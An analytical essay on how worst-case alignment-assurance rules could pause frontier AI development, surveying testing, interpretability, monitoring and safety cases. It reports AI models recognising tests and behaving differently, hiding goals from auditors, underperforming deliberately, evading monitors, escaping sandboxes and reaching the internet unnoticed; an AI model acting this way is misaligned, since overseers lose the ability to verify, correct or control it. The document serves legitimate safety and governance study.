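# Worst-case alignment requirements as de facto pauses in AI development

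## What worst-case assurance is, and how requiring it can halt development

A worst-case alignment requirement allows a developer to build AI above a stated level of ability only if the developer can show that the system would not cause a catastrophe, even if it had hidden bad goals. If nobody knows how to show this, the requirement stops development at that level without ordering a stop, whether or not its drafters intended one.

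Such rules concern frontier AI systems, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build them, and customers increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) considers a model aligned if it reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits people have set for it. The discussion below is more concerned with a model that puts a back door in otherwise good code than with one that writes bad code.

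A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as the ability to automate AI research, at which stricter requirements begin to apply. The assurance standard is how strong the evidence of safety must be once a model reaches that threshold. Developers usually present that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

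The easiest safety case to make is an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to do serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer lists capability red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. This argument also covers the worst case about the model's goals, since a model that cannot mount a serious cyberattack will not mount one whatever its goals are. Capability thresholds matter because they mark roughly where inability arguments stop working. Above them, the developer has to argue from the model's goals or from the controls around it, and both are much harder to establish.

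### Why passing tests is not enough

Most evidence about a model's alignment is typical-case evidence, which shows that the model behaved well in tested situations or in ordinary use. Worst-case alignment assurance is justified confidence that the model will not cause catastrophe even if it has hidden bad goals or receives the inputs most likely to make it fail. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* illustrates the gap with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 refused when asked directly how to end all humans, but people found many rephrasings that got an answer. One trick was to ask for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story that the user's mother used to read.

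In that example, a user causes the trouble. The harder case is a model that causes the trouble itself and can detect when someone is testing it.

Suppose a developer puts a new model through 100 simulated situations in which it could steal data, switch off a monitor or lie to a supervisor, and it behaves well in all of them. Either the model has no bad goals, or it has them and recognised the tests. How much the result should reassure the developer depends on r, the chance that a model with bad goals recognises any one test. Assume that such a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and that a model with good goals always passes. A model with bad goals then passes all 100 tests with probability r to the power of 100. If the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had bad goals, and r is 0.9, the clean record reduces that chance to about three in a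 million. If r is 0.99, it falls only to about 4%. If r is 1, it stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs.

These numbers are invented, and the assumptions make the tests look more effective than they would be, because a patient model might also behave well in a test it mistook for real use if it saw no good opportunity to misbehave. But researchers have built a model of roughly this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave during a test as it did elsewhere by adjusting its activations, the internal numbers a network computes while producing an answer.

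A developer also can't tell just by reading a model's output whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals can be inspected. In all six, a simple classifier applied to the activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet on a benchmark about honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

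A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also covers work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models that remark on being in a test mostly go on to act much as they would have anyway. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if tasks in real use are as strange as those in the tests, a model will be equally suspicious of both, so the tests remain a fair sample. Both points are good reasons to think that a given model is probably fine, but they don't provide worst-case assurance, which has to hold for a model that does cheat.

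*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. A misaligned model works against its overseers, so if ten clever people check its plans for hidden traps, it will look for a trap that all ten miss, and blocking some of its options achieves little. The training process does not work against the developer in this way. If half the models that training might produce were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. A critic of worst-case requirements can therefore accept that a misaligned model would defeat the tests and still argue that training rarely produces one. Much of the dispute over these requirements is about how often training produces misaligned models, the question on which the tests provide the least evidence.

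### The argument, and how long the halt lasts

The argument that a worst-case requirement amounts to a pause has three steps.

1. Beyond a capability threshold T, a developer may continue only if it has assurance A.
2. When a model reaches T, no method delivers A.
3. So development stops at T until some method does.

The result is a de facto pause, meaning a halt caused by a requirement nobody can meet. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, describes a rule that could have this effect. He thinks it reasonable to make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The rule sets no date and does not order anyone to stop, but it would stop developers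 if they could not obtain the certificate.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The second step is a forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. This supports the forecast for a threshold that models reach soon, but it is much weaker evidence for one that is years away.

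The length of the halt is the later of zero and the gap between two dates:

halt = max(0, date A is available − date T is reached)

Suppose models reach T in month 6 and a method that delivers A arrives in month 30. Development then stops for 24 months. Changing the threshold or the standard changes the answer:

| Case | T reached | A available | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 months |
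| Higher threshold | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Much higher threshold | Month 36 | Month 30 | None |
| Weaker assurance accepted | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| Assurance never arrives | Month 6 | Never | No end |

The last row alarms critics most. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett saw "a considerable chance" that society would impose an indefinite de facto ban on AI development, and argued that anyone weighing a pause should consider that outcome as well as a short pause.

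The table treats the two dates as independent, which they may not be. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a moratorium would lower the quality of alignment research by confining researchers to existing models. In a strong version of that worry, finding a method that delivers A takes 24 months of work on models that have already reached T. Raising the threshold so that models reach it in month 18 then delays A until month 42, so the halt starts a year later but still lasts 24 months. Carlsmith, though, emphasizes using AI systems to do alignment research, and more capable assistants might shorten the work. But a higher threshold may also require a harder kind of assurance. Anyone who proposes to shorten the halt by raising T therefore has to defend a claim about how safety research gets done.

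### Where the conditional halt came from

The conditional halt took its present form in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* by METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. A good policy sets limits (the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue), lists the protections those abilities require, and commits the developer to a response if the abilities arrive before the protections. That response includes being ready to pause further capability improvements until the protections catch up. The limits, protections and response correspond closely to T, A and the halt.

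One of METR's examples was a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. To handle such a model safely, a developer would need strong information security "and/or assurance of alignment, in the longer run". METR therefore already included alignment assurance in 2023, but mostly as a later measure, with security against theft and escape as the main protection until then. For more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and that nobody could predict when these would come. It said openly that a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause in such circumstances", so a safety requirement could halt development, as argued above, with no set end date.

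METR presented this as common ground. People who wanted a moratorium could support it because development would stop if dangerous abilities appeared, and people who thought the danger remote could support it because development would continue until then. This is a conditional pause, whereas an unconditional pause begins immediately or on a fixed date, regardless of evidence about particular models. A month after publication, METR edited the post because some readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the whole world could reliably keep.

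### What exactly stops

"Halt" can mean that a developer stops training more capable models, stops using a finished model inside the company, or withholds it from the public. In METR's example of a model that could help make biological weapons, the kind of halt depends on which risk the developer cannot control. If it cannot prevent users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it must secure them as well as it can and stop building models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

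Halting only public release does little about hidden bad goals, because the model still runs inside the company, perhaps writing the code for its successor. OpenAI lists the circumvention of oversight in internal deployment among the threats that increased situational awareness could bring. Halting internal use addresses that risk but gives up much of the model's value, including for safety research. A halt on training goes furthest, but it can also be incomplete. *We're Not Ready* warns about bans that cover large training runs but still let developers improve models after training, refine their algorithms and stockpile hardware. When such a ban ends or someone evades it, progress could be far faster than if there had been no ban.

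Who stops also matters. Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, where one developer slows down alone, from collective restraint, where several slow down by agreement or under a common regulator. A company's own policy can produce only individual restraint, while its rivals keep training.

### When the requirement does not halt anything

A rule can look like step 1 of the argument and still stop nobody.

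The requirement may cover release but not training. Feakins and colleagues find that many AI safety cases deal only with deployment, or cover development in limited detail. They criticise this as a departure from engineering practice, where a safety case runs from the start of design to decommissioning. Under a release-only rule, a developer can train past T without any assurance and argue about safety afterwards.

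The rule may contain an escape clause that lets a developer drop the commitment if less careful rivals are pulling ahead. In the same 2023 post, METR suggested that a developer could in some scenarios continue scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, provided it told its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. With such a clause, the halt ends when A arrives or when the clause takes effect, whichever is sooner. In the starting case, if rivals catch up in month 12, the halt lasts 6 months instead of 24.

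Developers bound by the rule may be able to rewrite it. They can always do so when the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has revised its own alignment requirement since 2023. METR asked that such changes not happen "in a rushed or opaque way", which might slow a rewrite but would not prevent it.

Whoever judges the evidence may instead accept a weaker argument as if it were A. METR (2026), a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, describes a real argument that could be accepted this way. According to the report, Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment, and limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards in place. This argument is much better than a clean test record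 alone, but it falls short of worst-case assurance because it relies on a search that found nothing and a judgement that the model was very unlikely to be able to fool the searchers. If a regulator accepted such an argument as meeting a worst-case standard, there would be no halt, just as if someone had lowered A, but the written rule would still require the higher standard. Feakins and colleagues call the extreme version "paper safety", an engineers' term for when the safety case becomes a form that people fill in to confirm what they have already decided.

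Among people who agree that a strict requirement would stop development, some accept the halt because they think safety research needs the time and will not get it otherwise. Others want development to halt only once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, and to resume when protections have caught up. The rest reject the requirement, either because they think no developer could supply the kind of proof it demands or because they think a pause would itself make catastrophe more likely, as *AI pause will likely backfire* argues.

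## Whether any current method can give the assurance

AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved". That supports the forecast that no method will deliver worst-case assurance in time, but a regulator can't learn from it how far each method falls short or whether more of the same work would close the gap. A developer seeking that assurance can test how the model behaves, argue that it is too weak to do harm, study its internals, monitor it in use, or try to prove that it has certain properties.

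### Behavioural testing

Tests can put a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of tasks and a developer runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. To lower the limit to 1 in 40,000, the developer needs about 120,000 trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 25,000.

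A developer can run 120,000 automated trials, but they provide little protection at scale. A model that handled a million sensitive tasks a day could fail 25 times a day and stay within the limit set by those trials. If any one failure could be catastrophic, the developer might want fewer than 0.01 expected failures over a billion tasks. That requires a failure rate below 1 in 100 billion, which would take about 300 billion clean trials to show. Aviation achieves very high reliability, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving from everyday reliability to that level takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

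The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer who generates 120,000 trials from 200 templates may learn little more than they would from 200 trials.

Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that tests resemble use. Suppose a model with bad goals misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it misclassifies 1% of tests as real. Only 1,200 of the 120,000 trials then provide any evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit weakens from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400. More trials help only in proportion to the share of tests the model misclassifies, which the developer doesn't know.

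A model could also pass without recognising any tests, by misbehaving very rarely. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks has an 89% chance of passing 120,000 trials, and would then misbehave about 100 times in 100 million uses. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, describes a test of whether the model could use this kind of strategy. The company had no confidence in the result because it had failed to draw out the model's full ability.

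Anthropic describes test recognition as the "biggest challenge" in its alignment assessments. To address this, it ran most of its important tests both normally and with the activations linked to test recognition suppressed, based some scenarios on real work inside the company, and drew heavily on data from early internal and external use. It concluded that it was managing the problem adequately for a model of this ability.

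METR was less sure in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial, so it considered the results not very informative without more work on how recognition changes behaviour. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

### Inability arguments

To give worst-case assurance with an inability argument, a developer must identify an ability that every route to catastrophe requires, show that the model lacks it even when performing at its best, and show that this will stay true while the model is in use.

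Google DeepMind published the best-known attempt in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks meant to stand in for those abilities and argued that it lacked at least one.

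Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), a team of six, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit and releasing its tests, but doubted that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

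The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they do not show how easily a saboteur could get a harmful change approved, but they do show that one approved change can be enough to do serious damage. This undermines DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth.

The reviewers also found moderate support for DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and the reviewers thought that tests of behaviour alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes.

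They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the argument when deciding to deploy the model. A fuller case might answer some of their objections, but one will get harder to answer with time. The argument relies on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth, and developers are working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because they make a model more useful.

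Anthropic's reports show how quickly such arguments can go out of date. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed the model's weakness first, calling it unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In early 2026 the company described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

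By then Anthropic was relying mainly on a staff survey to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three of the 16 respondents first said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, which left a final count of zero. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them and recommended proper tests. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It is hard to argue that a model doing that much of a company's programming is too weak to sabotage it.

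### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to work out what it is computing. Their methods could in principle reveal a hidden goal even in a model that behaves well because it recognizes it is being tested, since the goal may still leave some trace inside the model. For worst-case assurance, they would need to understand the model well enough to show that it has no hidden goal, or at least have a detector that almost never misses one, even in a model that is good at hiding it.

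Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 report that it doesn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from the model alone. It compared its position to that of neuroscience, which cannot rule out deception in humans either. It therefore treated interpretability as one source of evidence among several.

Researchers can test a detection method by training a model to have a known bad trait and seeing whether auditors discover it. Anthropic describes several such exercises, which combine interpretability with behavioural methods. In one, human investigators found the concerning behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained extensively to hide it. In another, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a form of deliberate underperformance on research, which is relevant to sabotage. In two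 later exercises, auditors caught all seven misaligned models.

The auditors succeeded on all seven models, but so few trials leave room for a high miss rate. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for a sample this small, and the exact calculation gives a plausible miss rate of up to 35%. Even that figure is generous to the auditors, because the seven models were built in two batches and so were not independent samples. Researchers had also made less effort to make the faults difficult to find than they had with the Haiku model. All the models in these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6. A model whose hidden goals arose by accident in training might hide them better or worse than a deliberately trained one, and seven successes are little evidence either way.

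### Monitoring

A developer can also assume that the model has bad goals and try to stop it from acting on them. Usually a second AI model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and blocks or reports anything suspicious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A high average detection rate is not enough for worst-case assurance, because monitors would have to catch the attempt that the agent considers most likely to succeed, before the damage is done.

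AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. It gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

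AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure is better for estimating ordinary risk, but a worst-case standard requires the 45% figure because it assumes the model would not refuse. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

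Detection rates like these might be good enough if a model had to try many times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical reading of the company's August 2026 assessment, describes Anthropic as arguing roughly that to succeed even once, a model would have to think about the plan so much that someone would catch it at least once. If a monitor catches each attempt 55% of the time and a model needs five attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 98%. That figure holds only if the monitor's mistakes are independent. If all five attempts exploit the same blind spot, the monitor is no more likely to catch the model than if it had tried once. The argument also depends on nothing irreversible happening on the first attempt.

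A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, even a perfect monitor would have only a 41% chance of catching at least one of five attempts. A month later, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

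Events in 2026 also showed how long real misbehaviour can go unnoticed. After a security incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models under test had reached the real internet without its knowledge. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, referred to three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs and asked whether the company could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in its first review, and in August it found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents.

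Some evidence becomes available only once people start using a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The think tank concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing permission. This is sensible advice for managing risk, but it is hard to reconcile with any rule that requires worst-case assurance before internal use, because the most informative evidence would arrive after the decision to allow that use.

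### Formal and theoretical guarantees

A proof could in principle cover every case, including those that no tester thought of. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will lead only to those outcomes. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier could provide a bound on the probability of harm.

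If all three parts were sound, the AI's goals would not matter, because the system would allow only actions that the proof covered. This is as close to worst-case assurance as any proposal gets. The approach is most plausible for narrow tasks. An engineer can describe exactly what it means for a controller to keep a chemical reactor below a certain temperature, and can model the reactor fairly well. Nobody has a comparable description of "does not contribute to a catastrophe" for a general-purpose agent that writes code, sends messages and advises governments. A proof also covers only the modelled world, so the AI might find a route to harm that the modellers left out. More capable AI can help write proofs and perhaps build world models, but people would still need a way to check that the world model and the definition of harm were right.

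Debate offers a weaker kind of guarantee. Two copies of an AI system argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, so that training rewards honesty even on questions the judge could not answer alone. Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate in 2025. A developer using it would have to show that training had made the system good at debate, that debating well means being honest, that the system stays honest once people are using it, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors.

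The sketch does not provide worst-case assurance because it has to tolerate errors. It suits research work in which an occasional false result does limited damage, but it would not cover a single action that could cause a catastrophe. The mathematical results behind debate also apply to players who have learned to play almost perfectly. Training might not achieve this, and a model with bad goals might deliberately avoid learning the winning strategy. Debate and guaranteed safe AI are still research programmes, and Anthropic's published cases for its frontier models don't rely on either.

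### Anthropic's combined cases

Since no single method is enough, Anthropic combines them. It wrote its report on Opus 4, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for a requirement in its safety policy that did not yet apply. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called such cases "uncharted territory" for the field. They titled it a "risk report" to make clear that they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a preset target, which a worst-case rule needs.

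| Models assessed | Anthropic's estimate of the risk | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | Very low, but not completely negligible | It is unreliable at long tasks, cannot reliably cover its tracks on complex ones, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals |
| Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Very low, but not negligible | Training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, an assessment found none, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them, and its limits make ambitious harm very difficult |
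| Most capable models of August 2026 | Low | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, hidden and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop most other kinds of harm |

Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and the people who wrote its assessment could not agree on a probability for the overall risk. They expected that models might soon be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards they had used. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ruled out consistent dangerous goals with "high but not perfect confidence". It knew of no way to fully rule out bad behaviour that appears only in situations it had not tested, and it expected deliberately planted back doors to be especially hard to find.

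METR had access to unpublished evidence and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, but METR says the company's check led only to the rewording of one minor point. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it recorded its position as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, which is the claim a worst-case argument depends on most.

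METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary risk, because many people had used the model in situations that no tester would have invented, and they would probably have exposed a model that sabotaged work clumsily or impulsively. They might not have exposed one that waited. Anthropic notes that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months, although it considers this very unlikely in models at or below the frontier of the time. The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 had already happened when METR wrote this in March, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use, but it shows that a developer can know of no incident simply because nobody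 has found it yet.

In August 2026 Anthropic set out its argument more formally. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

A worst-case requirement in effect sets the probability of hidden, widespread misalignment to 1. Suppose that probability is actually 1 in 1,000, and safeguards would fail to stop 30% of the harm. The developer multiplies the harm by 0.0003, but someone applying a worst-case standard multiplies it by 0.3. These figures are invented, but the change would also matter a lot for Anthropic's own assessment, which calls this kind of misalignment "very unlikely" but safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Mowshowitz rejects even that claim about safeguards, because misalignment that had gone undetected would probably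 not have been mitigated either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities.

Anthropic's overall estimate of alignment risk has also risen. In June, the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) put the risk at "very low". By August the company had raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Better behaviour in tests has not prevented this increase. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company attributed the risk mainly to the model's greater ability. If greater ability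 continues to add risk, developers will need stronger assurance with each generation to keep the risk from rising.

### Whether worst-case assurance is the wrong standard

A critic can accept all these shortcomings and still think the present evidence is good enough. METR looked hard for weaknesses and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, despite doubts about parts of the argument. Employers cannot read their employees' minds either, so they rely on people's records, limit what any one person can do, and check important work. Most organisations survive the occasional bad employee.

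The critic can also point out that no technology meets a literal worst-case standard. *Understanding* (Barrett, Bloomfield and co-authors) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision at hand, and finds them at every level of uncertainty. An engineer uses one when treating all the steel in a bridge as equally strong. If safety cases could not use simplifications, nobody could open a bridge or certify an aircraft.

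This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, but worst-case assurance allows some remaining risk, as long as the developer would still be confident if the model were working against its overseers. Engineers can use past bridge failures to predict future ones because a bridge can't deceive its inspectors. Employees are a closer comparison, since people do deceive, but the DeepMind reviewers identify important differences. AI systems can work faster and at greater scale, and can produce more than people can review. They are also more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, since 10,000 copies of one model may all share the same character, while 10,000 employees would not.

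A regulator could avoid the argument over certainty by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe and asking the developer to show that the model stays below it. Other high-risk industries use such figures. But Anthropic's authors could not agree on a precise probability for Opus 4, and the company still described the risk in words in August 2026. Without a number, neither the company nor its critics can show whether the risk is below the limit. If the standard is instead that well-informed reviewers judge the risk to be very low, Opus 4.6 met it in March 2026.

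## The view that the halt is the purpose of the requirement

Some people who favour a strict requirement agree that no developer can meet it yet, and conclude that developers should stop. They can accept METR's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, because they worry mainly about later, much more capable systems. The most detailed versions of this view come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now works mainly on policy and public communication. Its researchers want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

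### Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers of superintelligence could not learn from failure as engineers usually do, for example after a bridge collapses. They think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes caused by people using AI as a tool, but might not survive an AI capable of permanently disempowering it. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. Developers would then have to get the first such system right without having practised on one like it.

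This argument can hold even if the probability of disaster is low. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000 chance amounts to 8 million. The argument also depends on a halt reducing that chance, which is harder to show.

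The burden of proof matters most when a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the developer or manufacturer has to show that its activities are safe enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a statement to the US Senate that AI developers should likewise have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Suppose reviewers were as unsure whether a far more capable model could hide its goals as METR was about Opus 4.6. The developer could carry on if critics had to prove danger, but would have to stop if it had to prove safety itself.

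There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the test records and the staff who know most about both, and it makes the money. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could also strengthen its position by not looking for problems. Anthropic, for instance, found its January 2026 incident only by searching its own records.

On this view, a developer's failure to meet the requirement is a reason to wait, not evidence against the requirement. Similarly, if engineers cannot show that a dam will hold, nobody fills it, and few people would suggest relaxing the standard.

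The comparison with dams is imperfect because dam builders know how to meet their standards, so the rules separate good designs from bad ones. Supporters of a rule that every design fails have to defend it as a decision about the whole technology. A developer might also need to build more capable models to learn how to make them safe. Scher and colleagues would still stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because they expect much more invasive measures to be necessary once one exists, when governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains its successors.

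### An "Off Switch" and a "Halt"

Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which does not speak for the whole institute. They set out a plan in two parts. The first is an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, and Barnett and Scher hope people who doubt the danger would still want the option. The second is a Halt, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI.

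The Halt would cover training dangerous models and possibly further training and use of existing ones. Developers could still apply narrow AI to problems in fields such as biology and medicine, and governments would permit more as people came to understand AI systems better.

To check compliance, governments would mainly track the specialised chips that frontier AI needs. Developers need these chips in large quantities, which are easy to detect, and few companies make up the supply chain. Inspectors could visit data centres, and chips could carry hardware that reports their location or limits their use. Developers would also have to guard model weights and algorithmic secrets, since a thief could use them to continue the work elsewhere.

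Barnett and Scher describe three stages of the Halt. Governments would first deal with any emergency that triggered it, such as an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control. A short-term pause of months to years would follow, possibly starting in the United States alone, while governments negotiated and built up monitoring. The last stage would be a long-term moratorium, which countries would have to enforce globally.

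The moratorium could end once humanity had "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". This condition is close to worst-case alignment assurance, but it applies to a whole field instead of one model. Barnett and Scher think reaching that confidence would probably take years or decades of focused work, and that researchers lack even a theoretical roadmap. They want the Halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

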